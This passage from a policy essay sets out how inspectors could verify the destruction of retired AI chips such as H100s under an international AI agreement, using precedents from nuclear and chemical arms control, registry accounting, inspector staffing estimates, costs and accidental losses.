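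for a dead H100 and still break even. At that price, 100,000 dead H100s would cost governments about $1 billion. For an A100 worth $4,500, with a repair cost of $1,400, the figure is only $850. A program that offered scrap prices would therefore collect A100s and miss most of the H100s. It would also have to test what people brought in, because paying for dead chips gives sellers a reason to hand over fakes.

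Baker's illustrative system includes declared elimination facilities, which destroy chips that nobody will use again. In Baker's example of a violation, one of these plants falsely reports melting its chips. To detect this, inspectors would be present during a specified procedure, and unattended surveillance equipment would record it. Alternatively, states could store old chips for a set period before destroying them, so that any chips a plant diverted would already be unusable or obsolete.

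The waiting period makes sense if the agreement covers only the most advanced models. It is much less useful under a fixed FLOP limit, because chips do not get slower in storage.

### What arms control inspectors checked

Arms control offers several precedents for watching a state destroy weapons it might prefer to keep. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 gave the United States and the Soviet Union three years to eliminate a whole class of missiles. The overview *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* counts 846 American and 1,846 Soviet missile systems eliminated. Crews burned the missile stages or blew them up. The treaty did not require either side to dismantle the nuclear warheads, which crews removed first. An AI agreement would leave a similar gap if it certified the destruction of servers but let owners keep the accelerators.

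START I, the 1991 treaty on long-range weapons, had stricter bookkeeping for missiles on mobile launchers. Each missile counted toward the treaty's limits until inspectors had read its unique identifier, watched its elimination and signed a report. Paragraph 7 would apply the same principle to chips. The two sides could still disagree about what counted as destruction. Baker notes that in 2001 Russia disputed whether the United States had destroyed enough of the stages of one type of missile. A chip agreement could avoid some of these disputes by listing the parts that must be destroyed.

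The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed about 900 missiles a year under the INF Treaty. If the world's stock of AI chips stayed at 20 million H100s and each lasted five years, four million would retire each year. That is more than 4,000 times the number of missiles, so inspectors could not treat each chip's destruction as a separate event.

The Chemical Weapons Convention is a better model for this volume because its inspectors stay at a destruction plant while it operates and also monitor it with instruments. They confirm the identity and quantity of the weapons going in, and then that the plant has destroyed them. Scher and colleagues cite two domestic precedents for keeping inspectors at commercial sites. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission places two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant, and American meat producers may not slaughter animals unless government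 inspectors are on site. The meat rule could easily be adapted to forbid plants from shredding chips unless an inspector is present.

Nuclear safeguards are inspections that check whether states are diverting nuclear material to weapons. Under the standard agreement, safeguards end when the material has been consumed, has been diluted until it is useless for nuclear purposes, or has become "practicably irrecoverable". *A Proposal for Technical Criteria for Termination of Safeguards*, by Fattah and Khlebnikov, who worked at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), quotes this rule and proposes technical criteria for applying it to discarded material. A chip agreement would need its own criteria. A sensible test is that a well-equipped workshop could not get any computing out of what remains. A module with a smashed circuit board would fail this test, because a repairer could move its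 processor to another board.

### Why the numbers should match exactly

Nuclear inspectors also compare what a plant should have with what it does have. The difference is called material unaccounted for, or MUF:

MUF = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

The European Nuclear Society defines *material unaccounted for* as the gap between the real inventory and the stock in the account books. At a plant that handles powders or liquids, the gap is rarely zero, because every scale and laboratory test has some error. According to the IAEA's safeguards glossary, inspectors therefore ask whether measurement uncertainty could account for the difference. If the standard deviation is 10 kilograms, a shortfall of 15 kilograms is not statistically significant, even though someone may have taken the material.

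Chips are separate items, so counting them should leave no measurement error. If a destruction plant starts the month with 500 processor packages, receives 8,000, destroys 7,900 and ships none, it should have exactly 600 left. A count of 599 means a chip is missing or someone made a mistake in the records. Mistakes will be common, because technicians misread labels and workshops forget to report repairs. But inspectors can use chip identifiers to investigate each discrepancy, which they cannot do with 15 kilograms of measurement error.

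Whole chips can be counted one by one, but once they are shredded, the fragments have to be weighed like any other bulk material. If the plant's scale is accurate to 1%, a batch of 1,000 chips could be ten short and the difference would fall within the scale's margin of error. Inspectors therefore need to count the chips as they enter the shredder.

The glossary also warns about "MUF tuners", which are entries such as discards, transfers to waste and nuclear loss (material used up in nuclear reactions) that an operator can use to make the books balance if nobody checks them. An operator could misuse reports of scrapped or burned chips in the same way. The registry should keep "reported destroyed" and "verified destroyed" as separate categories, and close a chip's entry only once its destruction is verified.

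### A procedure from rack to fragments

No agreement has adopted a procedure for destroying chips. The procedure below combines the draft treaty, Baker's proposal and the precedents above. Suppose a cloud company retires 100 servers containing 800 H100s.

**An inspector seals the chips at removal.** The company gives the 14 days' notice required by the draft, and an inspector arrives while the servers are still running. The inspector reads the 800 processor identifiers electronically and compares them with the registry. Staff then pack the servers into crates, which the inspector closes with numbered seals that show any tampering. This catches an owner who says the chips are going to be destroyed when they are running elsewhere. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) calls the IAEA's use of such seals the most significant precedent for detailed hardware inspection.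 If each crate held 80 chips, four million chips a year would need 50,000 seals, about twice as many as the IAEA has installed at nuclear facilities.

When the servers arrive at the plant, a second inspector checks the seals, reads the identities again, and counts the processor packages inside the servers, which should total 800. These checks catch chips that disappear in transit, including from servers that arrive with some of their modules empty.

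**The inspector tests that the chips are genuine.** The plant powers up the servers, and each H100 proves its identity with its cryptographic key. It then performs a short calculation with a known answer while the inspector times it. A replica would not respond, and a cheaper chip with a copied identity would take too long. The timing matters because Scher and Thiergart doubt that the keys in existing chips are secure against the most capable states. A100s have no such key, so the inspector would rely on their identifiers and the timed calculation.

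Dead chips are the weak point of the procedure, since the inspector can't read their IDs electronically or have them run a calculation. The inspector would instead compare the markings on each package with the registry, then X-ray or cut open a random sample to confirm that it contains a real processor and memory. The inspector would also check whether the number of dead chips is plausible. At the Titan supercomputer's failure rate of 4% a year, about 90 of 800 chips would fail within three years, so an owner who presented 600 dead chips would need to explain the excess.

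**Workers destroy the processor and memory under observation.** They separate the chip packages from their boards and feed them into a shredder while an inspector and cameras watch. The test bench should be in the same secured room, and everything that leaves should be checked, so that nobody can swap a chip between testing and shredding. The rules also need a maximum fragment size, because a stack of fast memory is only about a centimeter across and could pass through a coarse shredder whole.

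**Reconciling the counts.** The 800 chips sealed at the data center should equal the number destroyed plus any that inspectors have held back. The technical body then closes the registry entries and files a certificate listing every processor identifier. An owner cannot use one destroyed chip to account for two, because the registry can close each entry only once. If a closed identifier later appears at a repair workshop or in a location check, either the certificate was false or someone has copied the chip's identity.

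This procedure does not cover chips that were never registered. It also requires inspectors whom the host state does not control, because a government running a covert program could tell its own officials to sign false records.

### Shredding, disabling and storage

Shredding is the most familiar method, but inspectors may do better to drill or cut through the processor and each memory stack. This disables the chip just as thoroughly and leaves the package in one piece with its markings. The plant could keep the damaged packages for a year, and a different team of inspectors could arrive unannounced during that time to check a random sample. That would solve much of the problem this section began with, because inspectors could still ask an owner to produce a destroyed chip. Engineers would first have to establish how much damage rules out any repair.

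| Method | Can the owner undo it? | What inspectors can check afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Shredding | No | Fragments, without each chip's identity |
| Drilling through processor and memory | Not in practice, if the damage is sufficient | Each damaged package and its markings |
| Software lock | A capable state probably could | Whether the lock still works |
| Sealed storage | Yes, by breaking the seals | Every chip |

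Locking a chip with software is cheaper than destroying it and preserves its value. Scher and Thiergart think that licenses added to current chips through firmware, the built-in software that controls them, are very unlikely to withstand a state's attempts to bypass them. They also discuss an enclosure that would destroy the chip if anyone tampered with it, which they estimate would take one to two years to develop and another year to produce and fit to existing chips. Until such an enclosure exists, inspectors should not treat a locked chip as destroyed.

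Sealed storage suits an owner who may want the chips back. The draft treaty already requires owners to switch off chips whose use inspectors cannot verify, with continuous checks that they stay off. Storage makes those checks easy because, as Scher and Thiergart point out, AI chips need racks, cooling and networking, so inspectors can see that chips stacked on a table are not being used for training. Stored chips also stay in the registry, so inspectors can keep sampling them.

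The danger is that a state openly breaks the seals. A hundred thousand stored H100s, once reinstalled and running at 40% of their rated FP16 speed, could reach 10^24 FLOP in about seven hours and 10^27 in just under ten months. Cameras would alert the other parties, but the warning time would be only as long as reinstallation takes. Keeping the modules at one site and the baseboards and network equipment at another would make reinstallation slower.

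Scher and colleagues considered destroying the world's existing AI chips. A state that wanted to break the agreement would then have to build up chip production first, which is slow and conspicuous. They concluded that this benefit was not clearly worth losing all the permitted uses of the chips, because they think inspectors can track chips and verify their use. Their argument is strongest for chips in large data centers and weaker for old hardware that owners no longer want, because destroying that hardware gives up little and ends the need to track it.

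### How many inspectors it would take

No one has published a measured rate for verified chip destruction, so any estimate of the staff needed rests on assumptions. Suppose owners send four million chips a year for destruction and 10% of them are dead. Suppose also that computers do most of the reading and testing, so an inspector spends one minute on each working chip and ten minutes on each dead one. That comes to about 127,000 hours a year, or about 80 inspectors working 1,600 hours each.

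The number of inspectors needed may depend more on the number of plants than on the number of chips. A plant with four inspection posts, each staffed 16 hours a day for 250 days a year, needs ten inspectors even if few chips arrive. Twenty such plants would need 200 inspectors. Five would need only 50 to staff their posts, so the 80 inspectors required by the workload would be enough.

If the average batch is 800 chips, sealing crates at data centers would require 5,000 visits a year, compared with the 2,900 inspections that Baker reports for the IAEA in 2019 and 2020. Two inspectors spending two days on each visit, including travel, would add about 100 people. This would bring the total to between 180 and 300, around the size of the IAEA's force of about 280. Bringing the chips to the inspectors takes far fewer people than checking them in their racks, which would require 4,000 inspectors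 for the same number of chips at Shavit's rate of 1,000 per inspector per year.

A state's withdrawal could overwhelm an inspection force of this size. Under the draft, a withdrawing state must give 12 months' notice and, in that time, either move its large clusters abroad under approved control or make them permanently inoperable. If it chose to destroy 20 million chips, the work would require roughly 900 to 1,500 inspectors for a year. The state might also refuse to let inspectors in. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the precedent of North Korea, which left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its weapons program despite sanctions.

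### Lost value, secrets and waste

Inspection would cost little compared with the resale value of the chips. At an assumed $250,000 a year per inspector, including travel and overhead, 300 inspectors would cost $75 million, or about $19 for each of four million chips. At Stoa's price of $25,860, four million working H100s would be worth $103 billion. That many chips could not all sell at that price, but even at a tenth of it, the lost resale value would be more than 100 times the cost of inspection.

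This is a good reason not to make owners destroy working chips. The draft does not generally require it, since owners can keep using their chips in a monitored facility or sell them to another monitored facility. If a government did order destruction, it would probably have to compensate the owners. Scher and colleagues note that the US government could use the Fifth Amendment to move chips into monitored facilities, because it allows the government to take private property for public use if it compensates the owner. Without compensation, owners would have a strong incentive to hide their best chips before an inspection.

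Owners may also object that inspectors will learn their secrets. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, describes a tradeoff in which the transparency needed to prove compliance can make a state less secure, and calls it the central political challenge for some AI agreements. Destruction is one of the easier cases because an accelerator's fast memory loses its contents when the power is off, and owners can remove the drives before the server leaves the building. Inspectors at the plant need to see only the processor packages.

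Verification could still expose some secrets. The number of chips that a military site retires reveals something about the site's size, and X-rays of a Google TPU could interest Google's competitors. Military chips could pass through a sealed collection point that mixed batches from several sites, and only the technical body would know which site each batch came from. For custom designs, inspectors could view the X-ray images at the plant and leave without copies.

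Complying with environmental rules mostly requires doing things in the right order. A recycler can still recover metal from a drilled processor, so inspectors should see the chip disabled before recycling starts. The technical body has the power to authorize salvage and could use it for drives, ordinary memory and power supplies, which would save a lot of useful equipment. It should be more careful with baseboards, because a covert program would need them to rebuild servers. Exporting the scrap may require the importing country's consent under the Basel Convention. If the chips are disabled before they cross a border, a lost container would still be a waste problem, but it would not leave working chips unaccounted for in the registry.

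### Fires and warranty returns

Some chips will go missing without any intent to cheat. Suppose a fire destroys a data hall containing 2,000 H100s, and inspectors can identify only 1,950 packages in the debris. The other 50 were probably destroyed too, but nobody can prove it. Under a limit of 10^24 FLOP, 50 chips are enough for a covert program. Reaching a limit of 10^26 FLOP in 740 days takes about 4,000 H100s, so 50 missing chips would hardly matter under that limit unless the same owner had repeated fires.

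The draft lets owners move chips in an emergency and notify the technical body as soon as practicable. The body then verifies what happened. A similar rule could cover accidents. The owner would report the fire at once and leave the debris in place until inspectors had searched it. The 50 entries would stay open, marked as missing after a fire, and the registry would add up such losses for each owner and each state. A total well above what other owners report would justify a closer look.

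Warranty returns are much more common than fires. At the Delta system's replacement rate of about 0.45% a year, owners of 50 million chips would replace 225,000 annually, and at Titan's failure rate they would replace two million. A returned chip has only changed hands, so the registry should list the manufacturer or repairer as its new holder. The draft's 14-day wait would be a nuisance for these returns, because a failed chip can leave a whole server idle. The technical body could give standing approval for shipments to registered workshops if the sender and the workshop both report the chip's identifier on the day it moves. If the workshop could not repair the chip, it would send it to a destruction plant, and the chip's registry entry would stay open until an inspector had seen it destroyed.
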